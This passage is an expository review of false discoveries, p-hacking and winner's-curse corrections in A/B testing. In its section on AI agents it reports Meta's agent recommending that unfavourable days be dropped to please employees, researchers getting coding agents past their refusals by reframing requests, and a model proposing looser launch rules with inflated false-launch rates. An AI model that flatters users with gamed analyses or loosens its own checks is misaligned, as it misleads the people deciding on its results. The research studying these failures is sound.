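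About 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a gain reached 90% confidence, the default threshold at which the dashboard labelled a version a winner. Among tests stopped this way, peeking raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40%. An earlier version of the study, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018), put the share of p-hackers at 57% and the false discovery rate with peeking at 42%, so the exact figures depend on the analysis. In both versions, a third of the winners would have been false without any peeking, mainly because about three quarters of the changes had no effect.

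Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, estimated the false discovery rate for 4,964 effects from 2,766 tests on a commercial platform. It was 18–25% at the 5% significance level and 28–37% at the 10% level. They attributed the rate mostly to the fact that about 70% of the changes had no effect, rather than to low power. They recommended two-stage designs that start with several versions.

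Peeking may be much rarer elsewhere. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 tests by 242 firms on another American platform and found essentially no evidence of p-hacking. Simulations showed that the study's methods would have detected even a modest amount. The researchers suggest that firms may learn from experience, and that a firm has less reason than an academic to want a false success because it bears the consequences for its product. The incentive argument is weaker for an employee or agency that benefits from reporting wins.

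The Optimizely data are also old, and in 2015 the company introduced a method designed to stay valid when customers peek at results. But when good ideas are scarce, even firms that run their tests honestly get false winners.

### When an AI agent analyses the test

Meta's ABTest Agent helps employees retrieve and interpret test results, while people still decide what to launch. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that a language model chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code calculates every number in the results. This protects against invented figures but not against p-hacking, because the code will correctly calculate a result even if the choice of dates is biased.

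In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavorable readings, to employees who wanted a positive result. Daley and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that researchers have found in language models. They do not give the number of sessions, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

The agent can also check another metric, user group or time window within seconds. Each check used to take an analyst's time, which limited how long people searched.

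Excluding data is sometimes legitimate. In one case, the agent found that a metric was counting events twice on days when the test switched versions. A team that finds such a fault should correct or exclude all affected days, including those that favor the new version.

Meta now audits completed sessions to check whether anyone searched across metrics or time windows, made exclusions after the fact, or extended a test after someone had seen its results. Employees may look anywhere when debugging, but should base launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed in advance. Daley and colleagues do not report whether the audits have reduced p-hacking.

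General-purpose coding agents have a similar weakness. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues had two such agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, analyse data from published studies that had found no effect. The agents refused explicit requests to produce significant results, but the researchers got around this by framing the request differently. Although newer models have since replaced both, an agent's refusal of an obvious request still doesn't prove that its analyses are sound.

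An AI system can also change the rules it uses to declare winners. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the launch rules for simulated A/B tests in a shopping app so that helpful features would launch earlier and more often, without unsafe changes. Each of 20 runs had ten rounds, and the model proposed one revision per round. When every revision took effect without a check, 60% of the runs at some point used rules with a false-launch rate above 5%, and the highest rate was 18%.

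Accepting only revisions that detected more of the helpful features raised the share of runs with a rate above 5% to 95%, and the worst rate was 82%. Looser rules launch more features of every kind, so a search for rules that detect more helpful features also favors rules that launch useless ones.

Sun and colleagues propose testing each revision on newly simulated data in which the feature does nothing. A revision takes effect only if the data show with high confidence that its false-launch rate is at most 4.5%. Each new revision gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck, so the required confidence rises every time. The allowed risks of passing a bad rule add up to less than 0.5%, however many revisions are proposed.

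With this check, no accepted rule had a false-launch rate above 4.4%. In one run the model proposed checking results daily, which would have raised the rate to 17%. After the system rejected this, the model proposed launching early only if the p-value was very small, with an adjusted threshold on the last day. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data the researchers simulated. The final rules also had a power of just 21%. Controlling the false-positive rate doesn't ensure that most launched features help. If 10% of tested features help, a false-launch rate of 4.3% and a power of 21% mean that about 65% of launched features don't.

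### Fixed plans and planned checks

The simplest remedy is for the team to set the main metric, the number of users, the duration and the grounds for excluding data before the test begins. The team can still explore the results afterwards, but it should test anything surprising again on new users.

If any of 20 metrics may justify a launch, the firm can divide the 5% threshold by 20 and require a p-value below 0.25%. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the metrics are correlated. To keep 80% power for each metric, the test needs about 1.9 times as many users. Combining the metrics into a single launch criterion avoids the need for these extra users.

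A plan can also include early checks, which let a firm stop a harmful test before it affects more users. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) lists several methods from clinical trials. The Pocock method uses the same significance threshold at every check, about 1.6% instead of 5% if there are five evenly spaced checks. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts at about 0.0005% and relaxes the threshold to about 4.1% at the end. Alpha spending sets how much of the 5% false-positive risk the firm may use up by each stage, so the firm doesn't have to fix the exact times of the checks.

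For 80% power, a test with five Pocock checks may need up to about 23% more users than a test with one final analysis, compared with only about 3% more for O'Brien–Fleming. But the Pocock test is more likely to end early.

### A test as a bet

Firms often want to check results whenever they like. *Always Valid Inference* (2015, final version 2022), by Johari and colleagues, defines a p-value that allows this. If a change has no effect, this p-value has at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05 when the firm stops the test, no matter when it stops.

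One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets that the change helps. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, and the shop assigns users to the two groups with equal probability.

1. Whenever a user in the treatment group buys something, the gambler's money grows by 2%.
2. Whenever a user in the control group buys something, it shrinks by 2%.
3. Users who buy nothing leave it unchanged.
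4. The shop declares the change a winner if the money reaches $20.

If the change has no effect, the next purchase is equally likely to come from either group, so the game is fair. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who quit at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The shop can therefore check after every purchase and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

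If the change raises the purchase rate from 5.0% to 5.2%, about 51% of purchases come from the treatment group, and the money tends to grow. It typically reaches $20 after about 15,600 purchases, or 153,000 users per group. This is close to the 150,000 per group that a fixed-length test needs for 80% power at the same 5% false-positive rate for gains.

The 2% stake is almost ideal for this lift, but the shop does not know the lift in advance. It can instead spread the money over many possible stakes, and those that do well end up holding most of it. Because most of the money starts on poor stakes, the test then typically needs roughly 350,000 users per group. The flexible test can still need fewer users than a fixed one if the effect is larger than expected. If the purchase rate rises to 5.4%, the flexible test typically ends after roughly 80,000 users per group, while a fixed test planned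 for the smaller effect would run to 150,000.

Optimizely advertises its sequential tests as fast and accurate, but whether they are faster than a fixed test depends on the size of the effect. A Bayesian test, which combines the data with prior expectations about the effect, also allows stopping at any time if the decision uses only data seen so far. But *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* warns that it does not allow looking back over a finished test and choosing an earlier stopping point. The betting test does allow this, because its guarantee covers the highest amount the money reached.

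### Testing a continuous stream of candidates

An always-valid test controls false positives for one candidate and one metric. A firm whose AI system keeps adding candidates also needs to limit the share of declared winners that are false positives. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) combines the betting test with online control of the false discovery rate, which works even if the firm does not know how many candidates will follow.

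Each candidate gets its own bet against the current version. The firm can add or drop candidates at any time, based on the results so far, and assigns new users at random among those currently in the test. When a candidate enters, it gets the significance level

α · g · (D + 1),

where α is the target false discovery rate, g is the candidate's share of the error budget, and D is the number of winners declared so far. The shares must add up to at most one over all candidates. A candidate wins if its money reaches one divided by its significance level.

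Suppose the firm plans for 1,000 candidates with equal shares and a target of 5%. The first candidate has a level of 0.005% and must turn $1 into $20,000. A candidate that enters after 39 wins has a level of 0.2% and must turn $1 into only $500. The requirement can be looser after many wins because one more false winner then has less effect on the proportion of winners that are false. If the firm does not know how many candidates will follow, it has to give later ones smaller and smaller shares.

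A helpful candidate's money tends to grow by a constant percentage per user, so the number of users needed to reach a target is proportional to the target's logarithm. With a well-chosen stake, reaching $500 takes about 2.1 times as many users as reaching $20, and reaching $20,000 takes about 3.3 times as many.

Sandoval and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. The 18 simulated months averaged about 634 candidates each, and at most ten were tested at once. The method kept the false discovery rate below 5%, while versions without the correction had rates about ten times as high. It found roughly 1,900 real improvements, 12% more than a version that did not relax the threshold after wins, and came within 30% of a method that was given the true effects.

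These numbers are probably too optimistic for real headlines. The simulation treated the click rates observed at Upworthy as the true rates, but part of the variation between them was noise. The true rates therefore vary less than the simulation assumed, which makes good headlines harder to find.

In other simulations, the method matched the power of an adapted clinical-trial design while using fewer participants. The helpful treatments in those simulations had effects of 25 to 55 percentage points, more than a hundred times the 0.2 points in the shop example. Large effects let the flexible test stop early, so a firm looking for small lifts probably won't reduce its sample as much.

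The guarantee also requires the firm to enter every comparison that could lead to a launch. If an agent looks at 30 user groups and enters only the best one, using the data that made it look good, the method counts one test instead of 30. A firm can avoid this by starting that group's bet at $1 and using only data from new users.

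## How firms add up and reward measured wins

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that large platforms add up the measured effects of their launches, for example by business unit and year, to decide where to invest. These totals tend to be too high because they include only the tests that went well enough to lead to a launch.

Suppose every change a firm tests really raises sales by 0.1%, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The firm launches a change if its measured gain is statistically significant, which here means above 0.196%. About 17% of the changes pass, and their measured gains average 0.25%. After 20 launches, the measured gains add up to 5%, but sales have risen by only 2%.

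More launches do not reduce the overstatement. After 80 launches, the measured total is 20%, but the true total is 8%. The overstatement has grown from 3 to 12 points, while the random variation around it has grown only from about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Chou and colleagues point out that a firm that runs more tests gets a more precise estimate of the wrong number. To reduce the overstatement, the firm needs more users per test.

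The firm needs about 119 tests to get 20 launches. The errors in the 99 rejected tests add up to about −3 points, which would cancel the overstatement, but the firm leaves those tests out of the total.

### Correcting the total

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, proposed a correction for such totals, which Airbnb's data scientists also described on a company blog. Let a change have true effect Δ and standard error τ, let k be the bar for a launch, and let z = (k − Δ)/τ. If the change passes, its measured gain is too high on average by

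τ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)),

with φ and Φ again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a note on Amazon's tests, proves this using Lee and Shen's ideas. In the example, z is 0.96 and the overstatement is 0.15 points per launch.

The chance of a launch is 1 − Φ(z), so before the result is in, each test adds τ · φ(z) to the expected overstatement of the total. The firm would need to know Δ to calculate the sum over all its tests, but it does not. Mudd and colleagues describe Lee and Shen's method as a plug-in estimate, meaning it replaces unknown quantities with measured ones.

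The simplest version uses each test's measured gain in place of Δ. In the example, this gives an average correction of 2.7 points, close to the true overstatement of 3.0. This version does worse when changes have no effect. If all 119 changes were useless, about three would still pass, with measured gains totaling 0.7 points. Subtracting the average correction of 1.3 points would make that total negative.

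A reader asked the statistician Gelman about Airbnb's work and doubted that its correction was effective. Gelman replied, "I think the right thing to do is fit a multilevel model" (*Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*). This model uses all the tests to estimate how much true effects vary, then shrinks each measured gain accordingly. If all the changes were useless, the scores would vary only as much as noise would make them, and the model would shrink the total gain to nearly zero. It also corrects each launch separately, which a firm needs to compare teams. Gelman did not test the two methods against each other.

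### Keeping some users on the old version

A firm can also measure the total effect of its launches directly with a holdout group, which keeps the old version of the product while everyone else gets the launched changes. The software company Datadog recommends giving this group 1–5% of traffic and excluding its members from all A/B tests. A second group gets only the winning changes. The difference between the two groups is the combined effect of all launches. It has no selection bias because the firm reports it whether or not it looks good.

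If the two groups in the example are as large as those in a single test, the comparison's standard error is again 0.1 percentage points, but the effect is 2% instead of 0.1%. The firm would easily see that the summed 5% was wrong.

To keep a holdout group, engineers must maintain the old version, and some users miss a year of improvements. The comparison also doesn't show which launches fell short, and selection may not be the cause of a shortfall. Novelty effects wear off, and two changes that each help alone may help less together.

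### Budgets based on measured gains

Kessler proves that gains are overstated more when tests have less power, so teams with noisier tests can get more credit than they deserve. Overstated totals would do little harm to budgets if every team overstated its gains by the same proportion.

For example, two teams each test 100 changes whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. The standard error is 0.05% for one team's tests and 0.2% for the other's. The table shows the expected totals in percent.

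| Team and launch rule | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Precise tests, significant gains only | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Noisy tests, significant gains only | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Precise tests, all positive results | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Noisy tests, all positive results | 8.9 | 1.8 |

If both teams launch only changes with significant gains and the firm divides its budget in proportion to reported gains, the noisy team gets 39% of the money but produces 14% of the real gains. If both launch every change with a positive result, the noisy team reports twice the other team's gains but produces only half as much real gain.

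Kessler took tests that Amazon ran in 2023 and compared the summed gains in an engagement metric with Bayesian estimates, which shrink noisier results more. The table shows four of the 12 product groups, and all figures are percentages of the uncorrected total.

| Product group | Summed gains | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 32.4 | 13.0 |
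| All 12 groups | 100 | 41.3 |

Groups 6 and 7 have almost equal summed gains, but the Bayesian estimate for group 7 is twice that for group 6. Kessler does not report how noisy each group's tests were, so attributing the differences to noise is an inference.

Nobody knows the true totals, and the Bayesian figures depend on how much Kessler assumed true effects to vary. In simulations based on Amazon's tests, the Bayesian total was less biased than the summed gains unless the true spread of effects was more than twice the assumed spread. If the effects of one group's changes vary much more than the others', assuming the same spread for every group will give that group too little credit. Some evidence also comes from 167 real Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new users. When Mudd and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to them, its average error in predicting the repeat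 results was 12% smaller than that of the original measurements.

A budget should depend on what additional resources would achieve, but even a correct total only describes past success. Sudijono and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of additional resources for three Netflix programs that share 250 million users. They estimated how much the true effects vary within each program, then divided the users so that moving some between programs would not raise the expected gain. The programs got 112, 89 and 49 million users. In a separate calculation, they divided 50 additional ideas among the programs, and the third program got none.

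### Bonuses for launches

Engineers often know more about their own proposals than their employer does, and their pay may depend on how many they launch. Liu, Liu and colleagues model this situation in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026).

1. An engineer develops a change that may have one of two values. Both the engineer and the firm know the first, or default, value and how likely each value is. Only the engineer knows the second value, and neither side knows which of the two is the true one.
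2. The engineer decides whether to test the change. A test costs the engineer effort and costs the firm staff time and traffic.
3. The firm launches the change if the measured value is above a fixed bar, such as 1.96 standard errors.
4. After a launch, the engineer receives a fixed bonus, a share of the change's long-run value, or both. The share is negative if the change does harm, but the firm can charge the engineer only up to a limit.

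The firm must choose one contract without knowing what the engineer knows. Liu and colleagues look for the contract that guarantees the firm the largest fraction of the profit it could make with that knowledge.

An engineer who bears 20% of a test's cost and takes 20% of the resulting long-run gain or loss will run exactly the tests that are worthwhile overall. But harmful changes sometimes pass, and a firm cannot charge an employee 20% of a million-dollar loss, so an engineer can profit from a risky test that loses money overall.

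Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed bonus alone is the best contract in their model if the default value is zero, even though it rewards lucky results. They consider this case realistic because Berman and Van den Bulte found that most tested changes had no effect.

Suppose a change has a 50% chance of being worthless, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of $100,000. A test costs the engineer $2,000 in effort and the firm $8,000. By the model's formulas, testing is worthwhile if the change would be worth at least $107,000 when it isn't worthless. A change at that threshold has a 10.6% chance of passing, so a bonus of $18,900 for passing just covers the engineer's effort on average. A change that is certainly useless passes only 2.5% of the time, so testing it would earn the engineer about $470 on average, less than the $2,000 of effort.

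This bonus guarantees the firm 89% of the possible profit, compared with 80% for a value share. The bonus pays more for a more valuable change only because that change is more likely to launch, while a value share also pays more per launch.

The best contract is different if the default value is high enough to justify a test by itself. The engineer may then test changes that also carry a moderate risk of harm, and the firm can deter this only by making the engineer bear some of the losses. The best contract is a value share alone if the firm can charge the engineer large amounts, and a share plus a bonus if it can charge moderate amounts. In some of these cases, and always when the limit on charges is low, no contract of this type guarantees the firm a positive fraction of the possible profit.

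### When further attempts cost almost nothing

Liu and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. Suppose AI cuts the engineer's cost per attempt from $2,000 to $20, while each test still costs the firm $8,000. If the bonus stays at $18,900, a useless change still earns the engineer about $470 on average, which is now more than the attempt costs the engineer.

An engineer who submits 1,000 useless changes can expect about 25 launches and $470,000 in bonuses. The firm also pays $8 million for the tests and gains nothing. But it records 25 wins with an average measured value of $234,000, or $5.8 million in total.

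The firm can prevent this by lowering the bonus as attempts get cheaper. In this example, the best bonus falls to about $210. A useless change then earns the engineer about $5 on average, which is less than the cost of the effort, and the firm is guaranteed more than 99% of the possible profit. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for high default values. If the engineer bears a small enough share of the total cost, and the firm can charge the engineer enough for harmful launches, the best contract guarantees the firm nearly all of the possible profit.

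A small bonus may give engineers less reason to look for better ideas. The model leaves this effect out because it takes the quality of a change as given. The firm could instead keep the $18,900 bonus but pay it only if the change also passes a second test on new users. A useless change would pass both tests about once in 1,600 attempts, so each attempt would earn the engineer about $12 on average. However, many good changes would also fail one of the two tests.

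### Whether inflated totals matter

Firms may benefit from testing even if they exaggerate the results. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) cites a test of ad displays at Bing that led to $100 million in additional US revenue. It also reports that Netflix and Duolingo credit their growth to experimentation. This evidence is weak because it comes from successful firms' own accounts, and the Bing test is famous for its unusually large gain.

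Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, provide better evidence by tracking start-ups as some adopted A/B testing. Adopters had more page views and introduced more product features. Younger adopters also failed faster, and older ones were more likely to grow large. The later journal version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports an improvement of 30% or more. Page views do not depend on how a firm adds up its wins, so inflated totals cannot explain the difference in page views. But start-ups choose when to adopt testing, and some may do so because they are already growing or have hired better managers.

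There is also a theoretical argument that inflated totals matter little, because a firm's real gain depends on which changes it launches, whatever it reports afterwards. Sudijono and colleagues therefore recommend launching every change whose expected value is positive given its test result. In their simulations, launching only changes with a p-value below 0.05 could give up nearly 80% of the possible gains. For one Netflix program, the 0.05 threshold would be right only if each launch cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists.

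In the example of the two teams, launching all positive results instead of only significant ones raises the combined real gain from 2.8% to 5.4%, but it also raises the overstatement from 2.1 to 8.0 points. A firm that chose the launch rule with the more accurate total would launch only significant results and get the smaller real gain.

The argument covers only the choice of what to launch. If the firm also uses the totals to set budgets or bonuses, the errors affect which changes people propose next. A correction can sometimes improve the choice of launches too. Shrinking alone does not change which results are positive, but a correction can also use a change's effect on one metric to help estimate its effect on another. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (2019) compared launching every change with a positive raw result to launching every change with a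 positive estimate that used this extra information. The estimated total gain was 40% higher with the second rule.

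## Statistical corrections for selected winners

After a test, a firm may want to estimate what the winner will achieve, how good the best option really was, or how much it lost by picking the wrong one. Berman and colleagues define a quantity for each. As before, w is the winner and b is the truly best option.

- The overstatement, or "selective" winner's curse, is S(w) − M(w).
- The "global" winner's curse is S(w) − M(b).
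- Regret is M(b) − M(w).

Subtracting the global curse from the selective one leaves the regret:

[S(w) − M(w)] − [S(w) − M(b)] = M(b) − M(w).

Suppose version A of a page would raise sales by 2% and version B by 1%. In the test, A scores 1.5% and B scores 3%, so the firm launches B. B's score is 2 percentage points above B's true effect and 1 point above A's. The difference, 1 point, is what the firm loses by not launching A. Correcting B's score to 1% would make the forecast for B exact, but the firm would still lose that point, and 1% would underestimate the effect of the best option, which is 2%.

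Regret depends only on which option the firm picks, so holding back data for a correction can increase it. If two versions have true purchase rates of 5.0% and 5.2% and 100,000 users each, the firm picks the worse one about 2% of the time. If it uses only half of the users to choose and saves the rest to measure the winner, it picks the worse one about 8% of the time, and average regret more than triples.

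### Shrinking the score

Shrinkage replaces a score S with its expected true value, μ + r · (S − μ), the same formula used earlier to set the launch bar. Here r is the reliability, s² / (s² + e²). If comparable changes have an average effect μ of zero, and s and e are both 0.1 percentage points, then r is one half and a winner that scores 0.3% has an estimated effect of 0.15%. The 95% range for its true effect is 0.01% to 0.29%, compared with 0.10% to 0.50% before the correction.

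If all candidates have the same noise, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. It changes the forecast and sometimes the decision to launch. If a launch costs as much as a 0.2% gain would bring in, this firm should keep its current version.

When some candidates' scores are noisier than others, the correction can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose candidate A scores 0.30% with noise of 0.2 points, and candidate B scores 0.15% with noise of 0.05 points. With the same μ and s, A's corrected estimate is 0.06% and B's is 0.12%, so the firm should launch B.

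The number of candidates does not appear in the shrinkage formula. Mudd and colleagues prove that the estimates need no further adjustment for selection if the true effects follow the assumed distribution. They give one exception, in which a firm tests a single change many times and uses only the tests that passed. If a useless change passes once in 40 tests with a measured gain of 0.25%, shrinkage still leaves 0.125%, so the firm has to include the other 39 results.

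### Where the prior comes from

Firms usually estimate the prior, the assumed distribution of true effects, from past tests. Noise makes past scores vary more than true effects, so the firm subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the scores. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) put the minimum at 50 to 100 past tests. They add that experimenters sometimes doubt whether past tests represent a new feature.

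AI-generated candidates give good reason for this doubt. Suppose the effects of past changes made by staff averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, while those of AI-made changes average −0.05% with a standard deviation of 0.05%. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a prior based on the staff's changes gives an estimate of 0.15% for an AI-made winner measured at 0.3%, but the correct prior gives 0.02%. If AI-made changes instead average zero but vary twice as much as the staff's, the correct estimate is 0.24%, so the old prior's estimate is too low.

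A firm with many AI-made candidates can estimate μ and s from the candidates' scores. If s and e are equal, the typical error in the estimated variance of the true effects is about 9% with 1,000 independent candidates, but almost as large as the variance itself with ten. Even with a large batch, the firm cannot detect chance error that all the candidates share, which is why shrinkage was inaccurate for some tasks in the instruction searches described earlier.

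The correction also depends on the shape of the prior. With a normal prior, the formula cuts a score of 3% by the same proportion as a score of 0.3%, even though a few real effects may be very large. Deng and colleagues therefore use a prior that combines changes with no effect, changes with small effects, and rare breakthroughs. In their experience, 70% to 80% of tests on a mature product show no sign of moving a metric such as revenue.

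They compared priors on more than 1,000 week-long tests of a product with millions of users, fitting the priors on half of the tests and checking them on the rest. To check a prior, they used it to correct the score from half of a test's users, then compared the corrected score with the result from the other half. Among 68 tests with a significant effect on engagement, the normal prior cut the typical error by 14% and the three-part prior cut it by 48%.

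A firm without past tests can guess what share of its changes have any effect. Under mild assumptions, a p-value of 0.01 raises the odds that a change has an effect by a factor of at most eight. If the firm's guess is one in eight, the odds rise from 1:7 to at most 8:7, which is a 53% probability, so the firm should estimate the gain at no more than 53% of what it measured. In the same 68 tests, this kind of rule cut the error by 40%.

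### Meta's hybrid shrinkage

Mudd and colleagues introduced a method at Meta in 2025 that shrinks large scores less. It assumes an average effect of zero and replaces s² in the formula with (S² + s²)/4, so a higher score also raises the assumed spread of true effects. The table shows the results when s and e are both 0.1 points.

| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
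| 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.50% | 0.96% |

In simulations with the right prior, ordinary shrinkage did best. When effects were heavy-tailed or the prior's average was badly wrong, it could do worse than the raw scores, while the hybrid method still improved on them. The researchers also simulated firms that require gains in two metrics but report only one. In these simulations, the hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage when the two metrics' effects were strongly correlated, but a larger squared error.

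On the 167 repeated Meta experiments mentioned earlier, the hybrid method predicted the repeat results with 21% less average error than the raw scores did, while ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12%. However, the uncorrected 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so selection had probably not distorted these experiments much, which makes them a fairly mild test of the method.

The hybrid method could badly overestimate the winner's value in a wide search. In the earlier example with normal effects, s = 0.5 and e = 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 3.62 on average and is worth 0.72. Ordinary shrinkage gives 0.72, but the hybrid formula gives about 2.8 because it treats a very high score as a sign of a breakthrough, although such a score is likely to be luck among 1,000 candidates. The hybrid method would also leave a large recording fault almost uncorrected.

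### Testing the winner again

Retesting the winner on new users doesn't require a prior. If a firm tested ten candidates and a control on 100,000 users each, retesting the winner against the control with groups of the same size takes 18% more users. Retesting also delays the launch.

The firm can combine the retest with the shrunken first score. Suppose the shrunken score is 0.15% with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, and the retest shows 0.10% with a standard error of 0.10. Weighting each by its precision gives 0.13% with a standard error of 0.06. The combined estimate is more precise than the retest alone, but it still depends on the prior.

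Bing commonly ran tests in two stages. *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* (Deng, Li and Guo, 2014) describes a way to use the results of both stages without a prior from past experiments.

1. A screening test compares two to ten candidates with the current version.
2. The best candidate goes into a validation test against the current version.
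3. The analyst simulates many similar screening tests to estimate the winner's overstatement, and subtracts it from the first score.
4. The analyst averages the corrected score with the validation result, giving more weight to the test with more users.

One method for making launch decisions is to compare a weighted average of the winner's initial and validation test results with simulated tests in which no candidate has an effect. In one simulation with ten equally helpful candidates, this method detected the gain 81% of the time, compared with about 68% for the validation test alone.

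The same users can take part in both stages if the firm assigns them at random again, which leaves more users for each test than keeping them separate would. For an effect of 1%, the correlation between the two results is only about 0.0001. But at Bing, the effect of an earlier version occasionally lasted for weeks or months. A firm can check for this by comparing validation results between users who saw different versions during screening.

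### Corrections without new users

Cross-fitting divides the existing users into two random halves. The firm picks the winning option using one half and measures it on the other, which serves as a held-out test. It then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two measurements.

The two halves may pick different winners, and each choice uses only half the data. With s = 0.5, e = 1 and ten candidates, the cross-fitted estimate averages 0.26, while the option that wins on all the data has an average true value of 0.34. The estimate is therefore 0.08 too low on average, a much smaller error than that of the winner's raw score, which averages 1.72 and is 1.38 too high. But the estimate varies from test to test, and its confidence interval can be too narrow in small tests with nearly equal options.

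The bootstrap simulates the test many times to estimate how much the winner's score is overstated. For each simulation, a computer draws users at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the real test. It then picks the winner of the simulated test and calculates how far that candidate's simulated score exceeds its score in the real data. After perhaps 200 simulations, the firm subtracts the average excess from the real winner's score.

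The bootstrap correction removes too little of the overstatement when the options are nearly equal. Any measured difference between two equal options is noise, but the bootstrap treats it as real, so its artificial tests have a clearer winner than they should. For two equal options with normal noise, the correction removes about 71% of the overstatement on average. Drawing fewer users for each artificial test makes the correction larger, but Berman and colleagues found that this can overshoot, and there is no established rule for choosing the best number of users.

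The conditional method in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) compares the winner's score only with possible scores above the runner-up's, because a lower score would not have won. It estimates the winner's true value as the value at which half of these winning scores would be higher than the observed one.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 3.0 and the runner-up scores 2.0, the corrected estimate of the winner's true value is about 2.7. If the runner-up scores 2.9 instead, the estimate falls to about −3.8, because only a very low true value would put most winning scores so close to 2.9. The confidence interval can also become infinitely long. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of p-values. At the 5% level, a winner with a p-value of 0.001 passes the conditional test only if every other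 candidate's p-value is above 0.02.

Wide searches often produce near-ties. Among 1,000 candidates with s = 0.5 and e = 1, the top two scores differ by only about 0.3 on average. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid method, unrelated to Meta's. They calculate an interval wide enough to hold for all candidates at once, then apply the conditional correction within it. In the near-tie between two candidates, the hybrid method raises the estimate from −3.8 to about 0.1, still far below the score.

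The limit has two drawbacks. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid intervals are reliable on average over all possible winners but no longer for each particular winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that they also stay slightly wider than ordinary intervals when one candidate is clearly best. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead add some randomness to the choice. They report shorter intervals than existing methods produce, and choices almost as good as taking the top scorers.

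### No method is best for every purpose

Berman and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations. When one option was far better than the other, the raw score did best on nearly every measure, because there was little overstatement to correct. When the two options were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias.

They also ran simulations based on data from Optimizely's testing platform, dividing 5,700 visitors equally among two to ten versions. On average, 82% of the versions had no effect.

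| Aim | Best method |
|---|---|
| Least bias in the winner's estimate | Cross-fitting, especially with few versions |
| Smallest squared error | Shrinkage, or the bootstrap with more versions |
| Reliable confidence interval | Empirical likelihood |
| Lowest regret | Launching the top scorer |

The researchers' empirical likelihood method adapts an older technique. It finds the range of true values that the data do not clearly contradict, and it uses a different cutoff when the top scores are close. The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues was almost as reliable in these simulations.

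Launching the top scorer limits regret because the choice uses all the data. But every version had the same number of visitors, so the scores were about equally noisy. If some scores are much noisier than others, as in the example where B should beat A, shrinking the scores before choosing should lower the average regret.

Removing bias can also make it harder for a firm to tell whether the winner improves on the version it would replace, because a corrected estimate often varies more than the raw score. In Hu and Tang's repeated searches, stricter rules for accepting a new leader did not improve the final result. A firm may therefore do best to use all its data to choose an option, then apply a separate correction when forecasting how that option will perform.

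### Offers chosen for each customer

These corrections assume that each candidate's score is unbiased before selection, as it is in an ordinary A/B test. The assumption can fail when a firm uses a model to choose each customer's offer and then relies on a model to predict what those offers will earn.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that claimed gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a model to estimate the gain, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy.

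Fitting a second model to separate data does not solve the problem if both models are wrong in the same way. Suppose a firm tries random prices between $0 and $10. Profit per visitor rises steadily to $1 at a price of $9, then drops to zero at $10. A straight line through zero, fitted to these data, predicts a profit of $0.95 at $10, so the firm chooses that price and earns nothing. A second line fitted to new data would make the same prediction, however many visitors the firm had.

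The researchers also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no policy could raise employment above the level from random assignment. The usual model-based method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugee data range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates this large when there is no real gain, but it does not show that the published gains are false. One of the teams that published these estimates has since developed estimates that do not depend on a model.

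If past offers were assigned at random, a firm can evaluate a policy using the customers who got the offer the policy would have given them. With 20 equally likely offers, this leaves only about 5,000 of 100,000 customers, so the estimate is noisy. The firm can reduce the noise by using a model to predict every customer's outcome under the policy, then using these 5,000 customers to correct the model's errors. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, provided that the firm chose the policy and fitted the model on other data.

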